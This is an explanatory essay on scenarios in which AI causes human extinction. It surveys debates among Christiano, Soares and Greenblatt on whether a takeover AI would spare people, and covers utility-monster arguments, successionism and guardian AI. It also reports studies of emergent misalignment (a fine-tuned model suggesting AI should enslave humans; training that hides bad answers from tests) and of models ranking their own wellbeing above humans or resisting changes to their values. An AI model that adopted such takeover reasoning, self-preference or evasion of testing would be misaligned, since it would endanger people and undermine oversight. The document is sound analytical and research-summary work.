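Humans are the only highly intelligent species we have observed, and they care a little about weaker creatures. In another exchange with Soares, Christiano estimated that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to what weaker creatures want. He finds it strange to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less. Developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for at least seeming kind. Because sparing people would take so few resources, he also sees almost no pressure that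 would remove a small amount of kindness.

Soares replies that there are many ways to care about people and that few of them leave people alive as they are. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and many of the rest are alive because somebody likes having them around. A machine might like something about humans and still prefer a version it had designed itself. He suspects that people who met a young alien species would act similarly, and would be more likely to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than to give them what they asked for.

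Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, also worries that a machine's values could change as it thinks harder about them. An idea such as kindness may work well enough in ordinary life but fail when a far more capable mind examines it. The machine might decide that it had no special duty to the people who happened to be alive. It might also prefer an idealised human to real ones. For a language model, that ideal could be something much better than real people at producing internet text.

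Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound harder than it is. Someone who wants to help people will usually change a plan if they hate it, and can learn that people object to being killed without having a complete theory of human welfare. Soares said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep the existing humans and warp them in ways it preferred. That could be horrible for them, but it would not be extinction if they remained alive and human.

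Several people who replied to Greenblatt raised a different problem: how a machine would weigh a small concern for people against everything else it wanted. Suppose it could eventually reach a billion galaxies, and sparing the Earth meant giving up one of them. If it set aside a fixed share of its wealth for people, a billionth would be enough. If it instead put each galaxy to the use it valued most, people would survive only if it valued them more than whatever it could do with a hundred billion stars. One commenter compared this to liking peaches much more than apples. A shopper with that preference spends the whole budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1 per cent for apples.

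Greenblatt says he means the first kind of concern. He thinks such concern is fairly natural, since even people with rather utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics think this reluctance is a human trait that training may not reproduce in machines. Current systems offer little evidence either way, because none has faced a choice on a similar scale.

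### Trade, aliens and unseen observers

Even a machine that didn't care about people might keep them alive if it got something in return, most obviously their labour. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to support this idea. Under the law, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. When each shifts towards what it does relatively well and they trade, Freedonia needs 25 hours of work instead of 26 for the same meals, and Sylvania needs 45 instead of 50.

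The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, so it doesn't show that a country would gain more from trading with its neighbor than from taking its neighbor's land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but often their work was no longer worth the hay they ate. Soares expects that human work, too, will not be worth the resources needed to keep people alive once a machine can turn their atoms into a better worker.

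Machines might also keep humans alive in return for something from another civilisation. If they spread through space, they might meet aliens willing to trade for living humans. Some philosophers and AI researchers take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, a civilisation that kept control of its machines might reward machines elsewhere that it predicted would spare their makers.

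Christiano suggests a version in which a successful civilisation could run simulations where an AI believed it had defeated humanity, and could reward the AI for behaving kindly. A machine that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a small reason to keep people alive.

Soares finds it plausible that a machine would store copies of people's brains and sell them to aliens, but he thinks that most people who ask why an AI would kill them aren't hoping for a place in an alien zoo. Others have pointed out that buyers would want different things. Some might prefer a frozen copy of humanity to a living population, and a machine that kept only digital scans could use them to rebuild people later if a buyer asked. On that reasoning, every living human could die even if trade preserved a record of everybody.

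Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered nearly as bad as death. He also thinks that sheltering people would cause about as much delay as rounding them up and scanning them. Still, his case for survival relies heavily on buyers whose existence nobody has established. When asked how much of it depended on trade, he guessed 60 per cent, with the rest coming from the machine's own concern, but said he wasn't sure.

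James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and colleagues address similar arguments to a future machine in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023). They suggest that it might find a use for people later, that it could be in a simulation or a trap, and that it might meet aliens or another AI that would disapprove if it had wiped out humanity. They also ask it to make sure it understands itself before doing anything so drastic.

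A rebuttal posted on LessWrong argues the machine's side. Its most effective reply is that many of these reasons would justify keeping only a few thousand people, just as conserving sloths doesn't require a billion of them. The machine could house the people in a space station and turn off the life support if they caused trouble. The rebuttal also calls the simulation argument a threat that nobody can test, and says that a machine that gave in to it would certainly lose its freedom. This last objection assumes that the machine values freedom more than safety, and there is no better evidence for that than for the claims in the appeal.

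The appeal and the rebuttal disagree less about extinction than their tone suggests. The rebuttal accepts some of the appeal's arguments as good reasons not to kill every human, but it objects to keeping billions of people on Earth.

### People as a danger to the machines

Soares also expects the machines to kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them closely enough. One reply to his post was that a powerful machine civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to every human using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

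Both views could be right, at different stages. A machine civilisation with the resources of a solar system would have little to fear from people, but an AI only slightly more capable than humanity might struggle to make itself safe without killing many people. Christiano and Greenblatt both take this earlier danger seriously. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue systems there were, the more likely it would be that one of them would benefit from mass death.

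Human coups partly reassure Greenblatt, who says they are surprisingly bloodless. The comparison is weak, as several of his readers noted, because people who seize a country usually want subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with. He has a better argument from *AI 2027*, where the machines have already won before they release their biological weapons. Killing people earlier would have risked a strong response while the machines were still gathering power.

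Even a machine that killed for its own safety might not need to kill everyone. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90 per cent of people would improve its chances much more than killing 30 per cent.

### Everyone, most people or a small population

Published estimates often concern different outcomes. A machine might kill everyone, kill billions and ignore the rest, or keep a small population in a shelter. Only the first is extinction, although the sheltered population could later die out if it were too small or if the machine stopped maintaining the shelter.

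In *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, Christiano gives a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance of a takeover that kills most people within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. His roughly even odds that a takeover would kill most people come from these two figures. They are not odds of extinction, because "most" means more than half. He has said that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant digit.

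Greenblatt estimates a 25 per cent chance of human extinction if machines take over. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the machines would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 15 to 20 per cent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. After some adjustments, he arrives at a 15 per cent chance of extinction from industrial expansion. He adds 4 per cent for machines that actively want people dead and 5 per cent for the struggle for control, then rounds the total to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about a third of people to die, so the expected death toll is half of humanity.

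| Estimate, given a takeover | Large numbers die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 50% chance that most people die | no figure |
| Greenblatt, commenting on Soares's post | 50% chance that over 99% die | 33% |
| Greenblatt, later revision of that comment | 40% chance that over half die, 20% that over 99% die | no figure |
| Greenblatt, 2025 notes | half of humanity dies on average | 25% |

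After further discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25 per cent and said that much depended on what counted as extinction. Unlike the strict biological definition, his treats people who agreed to become digital copies as survivors, so he would not count it as extinction if the biological species died out but such copies remained.

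Others who follow the same steps get very different results. One reader of Greenblatt's notes found his reasoning sensible but gave at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the machines would care about people even a little, counting trade as a reason to care. Soares said he hadn't tried to quantify his own view and didn't know whether he would put the chance of people ending up dead above 90 per cent, leaving aside copies of people that distant aliens might buy. These numbers are judgements about minds that don't exist yet, and no experiment has tested the steps behind them.

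Neither side disputes the sunlight calculation. They disagree mostly about whether a machine that had seized power would still care about living people as they are, and would set aside part of its total wealth for them instead of asking what else those resources could do. They also disagree about whether the machine would be patient and secure enough to wait a few months. If it cared in this way and could wait, people would probably survive. If it didn't care, their survival would depend on buyers or observers nobody has detected. Keeping people alive would also take more than a small share of the machine's resources if it were too impatient or insecure to wait.

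## Machines that judge humans inferior

In some accounts of human extinction, the machine believes that humans matter less than machines. A machine could also starve people by covering farmland with solar panels, without having any opinion of them.

Popular versions of this scenario mix four claims. Machines might come to despise people. They might give human interests little weight, as most people do with the interests of animals. They might conclude that beings like themselves matter more than humans do. Or people might reach that conclusion about machines and welcome being replaced by them. These claims need different evidence. For example, an engineer could believe that machines deserve to replace humanity even if no machine had ever formed a view about it.

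### Contempt and the gorilla problem

The English writer Samuel Butler published an early version of the idea in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. His letter *Darwin among the Machines* applied the new theory of evolution to engines and clocks, and predicted that humans would in time become "the inferior race". Butler didn't expect the machines to kill anyone. He thought they would need humans to feed and repair them, and would treat humans about as well as humans treat horses and dogs, but he still wanted every machine destroyed.

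In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers call humans parasites and declare themselves stronger and more intelligent. They kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then find they can't make more robots, because one of the humans has burned the instructions.

No argument about machine goals depends on machines feeling contempt for humans. One example is Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem", from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. Russell asks whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. His question is about power, but people often retell it as a claim about worth, in which machines will give humans little weight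 because humans give gorillas little weight.

Even if machines gave humans little weight, the way people have treated animals suggests that this wouldn't determine whether humans survived. People kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, and breed as many to replace them because they want to eat them. Commercial hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon, once among the most numerous birds in North America, though hardly anyone wanted it gone. Conservation programmes have raised the number of mountain gorillas to just over a thousand. These outcomes depended on what people wanted from the animal or its land, and on whether a few people cared about it. Machines that gave humans little weight would still need a reason to kill them, though they would lack one reason not to.

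### When a simple sum favours the machine

A machine could also reach a judgement about worth by argument. The best-known argument began as a criticism of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from whatever it consumes than other people lose. He objected that a utilitarian would apparently have to feed everyone to the monster.

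Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that engineers might one day build a "super-beneficiary", a mind that turns resources into welfare with superhuman efficiency. A conscious program might work thousands of times faster than a brain, and so fit many years of experience into a single year. It might run on cheap electricity, copy itself in minutes or feel pleasures more intense than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom separately consider "super-patients", whose interests would count for more than a human's even when the same amount of welfare was at stake.

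Suppose there are 100 units of energy to share. A human gets 1 unit of welfare from each, and a digital mind gets 1,000:

All the energy to humans: 100 × 1 = 100

All the energy to digital minds: 100 × 1,000 = 100,000

If humans kept 1 unit of energy, the total would be 99,001, or about 99 per cent of the maximum. But anyone maximising the total would take that unit too, because digital minds would turn it into 1,000 units of welfare instead of 1. They would let humans live only if humans lost more welfare by dying than digital minds could gain from the same energy.

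Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend giving super-beneficiaries everything. They argue that giving them 99.99 per cent and leaving humans the rest would be almost as good in terms of total wellbeing, and could make humans far richer than they are now if the digital economy grew large enough. They favour arrangements that do well by several moral theories at once.

Other moral theories reject a much earlier step in the argument. Nozick's own answer was that people have rights, which limit what anyone may do to them however large the benefit to others. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons. A digital mind's pleasure doesn't compensate the human who died for it. Someone who shares this view can accept that digital minds are persons and still deny that a greater capacity for pleasure gives them a better right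 to live than humans have, just as few people think that a cheerful man has a better right to live than a depressed one.

Having a weaker claim to resources also does not make it permissible to kill someone. Doctors with one dose of a drug may give it to the patient who would benefit most, but they may not kill the other patient for his organs. Much of the welfare that the argument counts would also belong to digital minds that do not exist yet. On one common view in ethics, not creating a mind harms nobody, whereas killing a person harms someone. Strict utilitarians reject both distinctions in principle, so the argument for extinction should be most persuasive to them and weak for almost everyone else.

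The argument also requires machines that feel something. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), Ren and colleagues tried to measure something like wellbeing in 56 models by asking which of their experiences they preferred, including conversations, images and audio clips. The models' reports were reasonably coherent, and more so in larger models. However, a system could produce coherent reports without feeling anything, so the results don't show that any current model has wellbeing that should be counted in the total.

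### Whether a more intelligent mind would be more moral

Some people expect a superintelligence to see that killing everyone is wrong. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compared reasoning to stepping onto an escalator. Once people start to justify their conduct to others, consistency leads them to consider the interests of outsiders too, and a better reasoner might go further.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that the usual case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The word refers to general intelligence in the claim that a machine could outwit humanity, but only to skill at choosing means to an end in claims about the machine's own goals. A machine with general intelligence could presumably also examine its goals.

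Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, by contrast, implies that a machine might understand human morality perfectly and be unmoved by it. History offers some support for this. Eight of the 15 officials at the Wannsee Conference of 1942, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, held doctorates. Their example shows that clever people can reason well about means to an atrocious end, though it doesn't refute Singer, whose claim is about careful reasoning, not education.

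Singer's answer also doesn't guarantee human safety, because if better reasoning leads to moral truth, our safety depends on what that truth is. A machine that became convinced of the simple sum, and of its own enormous capacity for welfare, might conclude on moral grounds that it should replace people.

Researchers have looked for this drift in current models. Pfeffer and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers to trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test with four models and four wordings of each dilemma. The reasoning models didn't stand out on the standard trolley problem, where GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, gave utilitarian answers 99 to 100 per cent of the time once the wording removed the effects of framing and memorised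 text. Reasoning models were more utilitarian on some wordings, but the study found no general shift towards utilitarianism. Trolley problems are a poor guide to how a machine would weigh its own welfare against humanity's, because the machine has nothing at stake in them.

### People who welcome replacement

Critch and Tsimerman list the wish for a "fresh start," in which AI replaces humans and their flaws, among the motives that might lead people to seek omnicide. The best-known thinkers who welcome replacement don't call for killing anyone.

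Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described future machines in *Mind Children* (1988) as humanity's offspring. He expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a while, until the machines left to seek their own fortunes and humans "silently fade away". In *Robot* (1999) he advised giving the machines every advantage and bowing out when humans could no longer contribute. He thought little of value need be lost, because the machines would carry human culture forward.

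Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how software learns from rewards, thinks machines or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole with an agreed view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people can choose to regard the machines as children to be proud of. He favours cooperation between humans and machines, and distrusts central control of AI for much the same reasons as he distrusts central control of people.

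Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and media firm, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that a person would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He doubts that the current race between companies would produce such a being, and has called for international governance of the most advanced AI.

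The last step in Sutton's argument is the easiest to dispute. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the most intelligent people rarely govern, and laws and votes can keep power from people who would otherwise take it. Even if his prediction is right, it doesn't show that people should welcome the outcome. Moravec's comparison to parents and children has a similar weakness. Parents usually die before their children, but the children don't cause their deaths, and the species survives.

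Consciousness is a problem for all three. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a future full of technological wonders with nobody to enjoy them, a "Disneyland without children". If the successors felt nothing, replacement would destroy everything that matters on most theories of value, including the simple sum. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that even conscious successors might not be enough. A mind that lacked just one human value, such as a dislike of boredom, might spend eternity repeating a single optimal experience. Faggella's conditions partly address these worries, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine meets them.

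Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests that the belief appeals to people who expect or are building powerful AI because they find its danger painful to think about. Seeing the machines as worthy heirs lets them treat that danger as something to celebrate. This may explain why the belief spreads, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

Even if machines took over peacefully, humans could still go extinct by having fewer and fewer children. The belief that machines deserve to take over might have a more immediate effect on the people who build AI, because a developer who holds it has less reason to make sure that humans can stop the machines.

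### Models trained to write insecure code

Language models have produced statements that place AI above people, most famously in experiments that Jan Betley and colleagues released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. Betley's team fine-tuned models, giving finished models further training on a small set of examples. The examples were code with security holes and had nothing to do with the relative worth of humans and machines.

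According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80 per cent of the time. It also gave bad answers to 20 per cent of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, its answers included the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task "emergent misalignment". The 20 per cent covers every kind of bad answer, including violent advice, so the share that ranked AI above humans was smaller.

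Later studies have reused the test. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) put eight open-ended questions to four families of models, collected 30 answers to each question and used GPT-4o to grade them. Every family scored worse after training on insecure code. The researchers also trained other copies on secure code as a control, which helps separate the effect of the insecure examples from the damage that any extra training can do.

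In a second control, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same faulty code, but with requests that gave an educational reason for wanting it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that this removed most of the effect. The apparent intention behind the code evidently mattered more than the code itself. A model that learns to slip security holes into a stranger's program without warning may be learning to act as a malicious character, including that character's opinions on subjects other than code.

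Human writing contains many malicious machines for a model to imitate, such as Čapek's robots. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, chose the misaligned answer to less than 1 per cent of multiple-choice questions. When told to pick what a misaligned AI would choose, it gave the misaligned answer 99 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning could therefore bring out a role the model had already learned, even if the model had not reasoned its way to a low opinion of humanity.

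The effect varies a lot. Science Media Centre Spain put it at up to half of cases in strong models such as GPT-4o. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found it consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), mostly at the largest sizes. Another study, by Dickson, found a rate well under 1 per cent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared insecure-code and secure-code versions of each model and found no effect in seven models.

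*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours and found that models with the same overall misalignment rate could differ in which ones they showed, so a model with a high rate may not belittle humans. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that further training on good behaviour could hide bad answers from standard tests without removing all of them, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model is safe.

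These experiments show that seemingly unrelated training can lead a model to produce contemptuous text about humans. In most of them, researchers deliberately chose harmful training examples, and the result was text in a conversation. None shows a model acting on a settled view that humans have little worth.

### How models trade lives against one another

Other researchers have looked for rankings in models that nobody had trained to misbehave. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

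They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When the two averages are equal, the chance is one half. If this formula predicts a model's answers well, the model's preferences are coherent. The largest models produced circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in less than 1 per cent of cases.

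To compare the value of lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people whom each outcome saved from terminal illness. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b for each group, where N is the number of people. If two groups have the same *a*, one life in the first is worth as much as N lives in the second when

N = exp((b₁ − b₂) / a)

With *a* equal to 1 and a gap of 2.3 between the *b* values, N is about 10. Halving the gap would reduce N to about 3. Small changes in a model's answers can therefore greatly change the apparent value of a life.

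By this method, GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth roughly 10 American ones. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. If asked directly, it might deny preferring one country's people to another's. More reassuringly, the study found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though they were also less willing to have their values changed.

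Critics soon questioned whether the models understood the questions as choices about who would live. "Which state of the world would you prefer?" can be read as asking which piece of news is better. When one critic reworded it to say that the people in the rejected option would die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. The same critic found that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, valued healthy years for "you" much more than healthy years for "you (an AI assistant)". It may have answered as if "you" were a person, in which case its apparent selfishness had little to do with valuing machines. Mazeika replied that the question was deliberately about states of the world, and that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to equality.

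*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested newer models in more realistic settings. Five models were given tasks, such as writing a news article or a school essay, that included a choice between outcomes. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed across settings. Saving a life still ranked above receiving money, for example. But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the smallest. Human life and self-preservation were among the least stable subjects. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none when it was a news article, a Reddit post or a bare question.

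That makes it hard to say whether this model values AI above human life. It ranked AI higher in some settings, which is reason enough for concern, but no single ranking held across all of them. The Center for AI Safety's more recent *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but it doesn't settle the question because it ranks prominent people, companies and countries rather than comparing machines with humans.

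A stable ranking would matter most if it guided the model's actions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven recent models had coherent preferences about policies and about saving the lives of different animals, nationalities and religious groups. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low.

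| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | Which version they counted | Share of decided comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea for greater effort against no plea | Plea | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

A panel of other language models judged the work without knowing which version was which. Offering the models outcomes they preferred made no reliable difference to the quality of their writing, although other changes to the prompt clearly did. A model's answers about whose lives it values may therefore be a poor guide to what it will work for. But writing a better essay for a reward is different from letting people die to protect a machine. Anthropic's experiment with the trapped executive came closer to that choice, though it tested how models responded to being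 replaced, not whether they judged a human life to be worth less than their own.

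## Machines that control or reduce humanity for its own good

A machine could value human lives highly and still endanger humanity. It might take control of people to protect them from one another, or conclude that they would suffer less if there were fewer of them.

### The case for a guardian

Some people think humanity has become too dangerous to itself to go unsupervised. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, AI researcher Goertzel (2011) made a serious proposal for a machine supervisor roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance systems and control factories, self-driving cars and a huge number of robots. It would delay the "Singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can predict or steer what follows. The delay would give people more time to work out how to make the Singularity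 go well.

Goertzel wanted the machine to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. It would block any technology that threatened its work, and it would avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It wouldn't change its goals or quickly make itself more intelligent. Within 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a guardian that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

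Goertzel claims that nobody can in practice halt the progress of technology. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, and governments find it harder to watch them all. He imagines a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists joining terrorists who want to bring down civilisation. He says he hates bosses and bureaucracies but expects life without governments would be worse, and he sees a guardian as similarly necessary.

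Turchin and Denkenberger make a similar argument about engineered pandemics. If thousands of people could each create dangerous pathogens, humanity might not be able to stop them all without a global control system, and they think such a system would probably need a limited form of superintelligence. A guardian with enough control over the world's armies might also prevent a nuclear war.

The benefit could be large even if the danger in any one year were small. Suppose people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping themselves out each year. Over 200 years, that would add up to

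1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If survival were all that mattered, it would make sense to build a guardian that removed an 18 per cent risk of extinction as long as the guardian itself were less likely than that to cause extinction, but nobody knows how large either risk is.

Goertzel's case depends on the guardian being much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while it redesigns itself. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted this, suggesting that making the guardian safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the same problems. Goertzel's design avoids one of these problems because the machine doesn't redesign itself, but somebody still has to state its goals correctly. He admits he has no perfect solution. He would tell the machine to stay open to the possibility that it had misread its goals, but concedes that it could misread that instruction too.

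Nuclear false alarms are another reason to be cautious about machine guardians. Turchin and Denkenberger note that computer mistakes have been one of the main causes of nuclear near misses, and that only quick human intervention prevented war. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. If a guardian could overrule people, they could no longer stop it from acting on a false alarm.

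### Guardians in fiction

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in the magazine Astounding in 1947, black robots called humanoids arrive in a small town and offer their services for free. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." They soon replace police officers and bank tellers, and they forbid anything that might hurt someone. People can't dismiss them, and when people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy. They eventually do this to their inventor, who built them after an earlier discovery of his led to a war that destroyed his planet.

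Goertzel argues that a guardian would have no reason to turn greedy or tyrannical, because "power corrupts" describes human psychology. Williamson's humanoids are consistent with this, since they never become selfish, but they make life unbearable by following their instructions without exception. Goertzel's rule against unpopular actions might prevent this, unless the machine could change what people wanted. In Williamson's story, everyone who has had the surgery approves of the humanoids.

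Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that Isaac Asimov's robots follow much the same basic rules. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. This law takes priority over obeying orders, and its clause about inaction gives robots a duty to interfere.

Asimov later added a "zeroth law", which puts humanity as a whole ahead of any individual. The idea already appears in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which machines that run the world economy deliberately make small errors to reduce their human opponents' influence. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot lets a plot to make the Earth slowly radioactive go ahead because he expects that people will then settle the galaxy. His uncertainty about whether he has helped humanity destroys his mind.

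Stories like these can show that a reasonable-sounding rule permits something terrible, but not how likely that outcome is. Humanity survives in all of them, because a robot that let everyone die would break its rules. Protection would end in extinction only if the machines protecting people broke down or people stopped having enough children.

### Dependence, birth control and comfort

People who let a guardian AI run the world for generations might lose the ability to run it themselves. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that power generation, transport and food production once worked without computers but are coming to depend on them completely. If a single AI controlled everything, all of it could stop at once. The AI might have a bug that nobody could find by testing, because such a complex system has too many possible states. It might also halt because it had finished its task.

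Goertzel's 200-year limit wouldn't remove this danger. By the time it expired, nearly seven generations would have grown up under the guardian, and perhaps nobody alive would ever have run a farm or a power station without it. If the guardian had also suppressed dangerous technologies, people might lack the tools to deflect an asteroid or fight a new disease.

E. M. Forster described such a breakdown in "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live alone in underground rooms, where a vast machine supplies their food, air and conversation. They die when it fails, but some exiles survive on the surface. In a real breakdown, farmers and hunters who had never relied on the machine would probably survive too. However, a guardian with orders to protect everyone would have reason to reach these people, perhaps with medicine at first, and they might come to depend on the guardian. A competent guardian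 would presumably foresee its own failure and make sure that some people kept the skills to live without it.

A guardian might also interfere with reproduction. Pregnancy and childbirth kill more than 200,000 women a year, so a machine with orders to prevent harm might discourage both. An instruction to minimise the number of deaths would be more dangerous, because everyone who is born eventually dies, so preventing a birth prevents a death. If the machine also abolished ageing, as Goertzel hoped it would, the species could last a long time with few births. Otherwise, humanity's survival would depend on whether the machine relaxed its limits on births while enough people could still have children to reverse the decline.

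People might also stop having children without any rule against it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that AI-powered entertainment, combined with technology that acts directly on the brain, could be so addictive that people would withdraw from normal life, die younger and have few children. They see an early sign in the Japanese *hikikomori*, people who shut themselves away at home. This is weak evidence, since *hikikomori* are a small minority and birth rates have fallen in many countries for many reasons. But if people did withdraw in this way, a guardian machine whose goal was to keep them content might have no reason to intervene.

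### Targets that are easiest to meet with no people

In these cases, extinction would be an accident. It could also be the best way to meet a well-meant target. If *N* is the number of people and *s* is the average suffering per person, total suffering is

S = N × s

As long as average suffering per person (*s*) is above zero, each person adds to total suffering on average, so the total is lowest when the number of people (*N*) is zero. A machine could instead try to reduce *s* to zero, but it would have to prevent every headache and every bereavement.

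Other targets have different loopholes.

| Target | Score with no people | What would do as well or better |
|---|---|---|
| Least total suffering | 0, the best possible | People who never suffer would do as well |
| Least average suffering | Undefined | One person who suffers very little |
| Least total emissions | 0 | Clean industry would do as well, and removing carbon from the air would do better |
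| Greatest total welfare | 0 | Any population whose welfare is positive overall |
| Greatest average welfare | Undefined | One very happy person |

A machine told to minimize average suffering can lower the average by killing whoever suffers most. If five people's suffering measures 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average is 4, and it falls to 2.5 if the person at 10 dies. An average may seem a safer target because it can't be calculated for an empty world, but the machine could keep killing until only one person remained, and the species would end when that person died.

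A target for emissions gives a machine less reason to kill people, because engineers can cut emissions per person to zero without hurting anyone. The machine would prefer killing people only if that were quicker or easier. Total welfare is the only target in the table that normally rewards having more people, as long as their lives are good on balance. A machine pursuing it might still replace humans with beings that produced more welfare, for the reasons given in the argument about super-beneficiaries.

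Philosophers recognized the problem with minimizing total suffering long before anyone could build such a machine. Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should demand less suffering instead of more happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would reduce suffering, because everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying. A ruler who cared only about reducing suffering would therefore have a duty to use it. Smart called this ruler a "benevolent world-exploder" and considered the act wicked. He added that the killing might not need to be painless, because a lifetime's toothache and illness will usually outweigh a brief pain at the end.

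Popper's two other principles were to resist tyranny and to tolerate the tolerant. Smart thought that anyone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would have to override them. We resist even benevolent tyrants because they cause misery in the long run, but after the explosion no one would be left to suffer.

Smart thought that ordinary utilitarianism did better, because it also counts the happiness that the weapon would destroy. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, replies that it faces a parallel problem. Suppose somebody could kill everyone and create new beings in their place, with these results:

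| Choice | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave people alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill and replace everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

A negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, would kill everyone, while a traditional utilitarian would kill everyone and replace them. If it were impossible to kill people without replacing them, the negative utilitarian would leave them alone, but the traditional utilitarian would still kill and replace them. Knutsson concludes that arguments of this kind are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, and he finds the traditional view's implications more objectionable.

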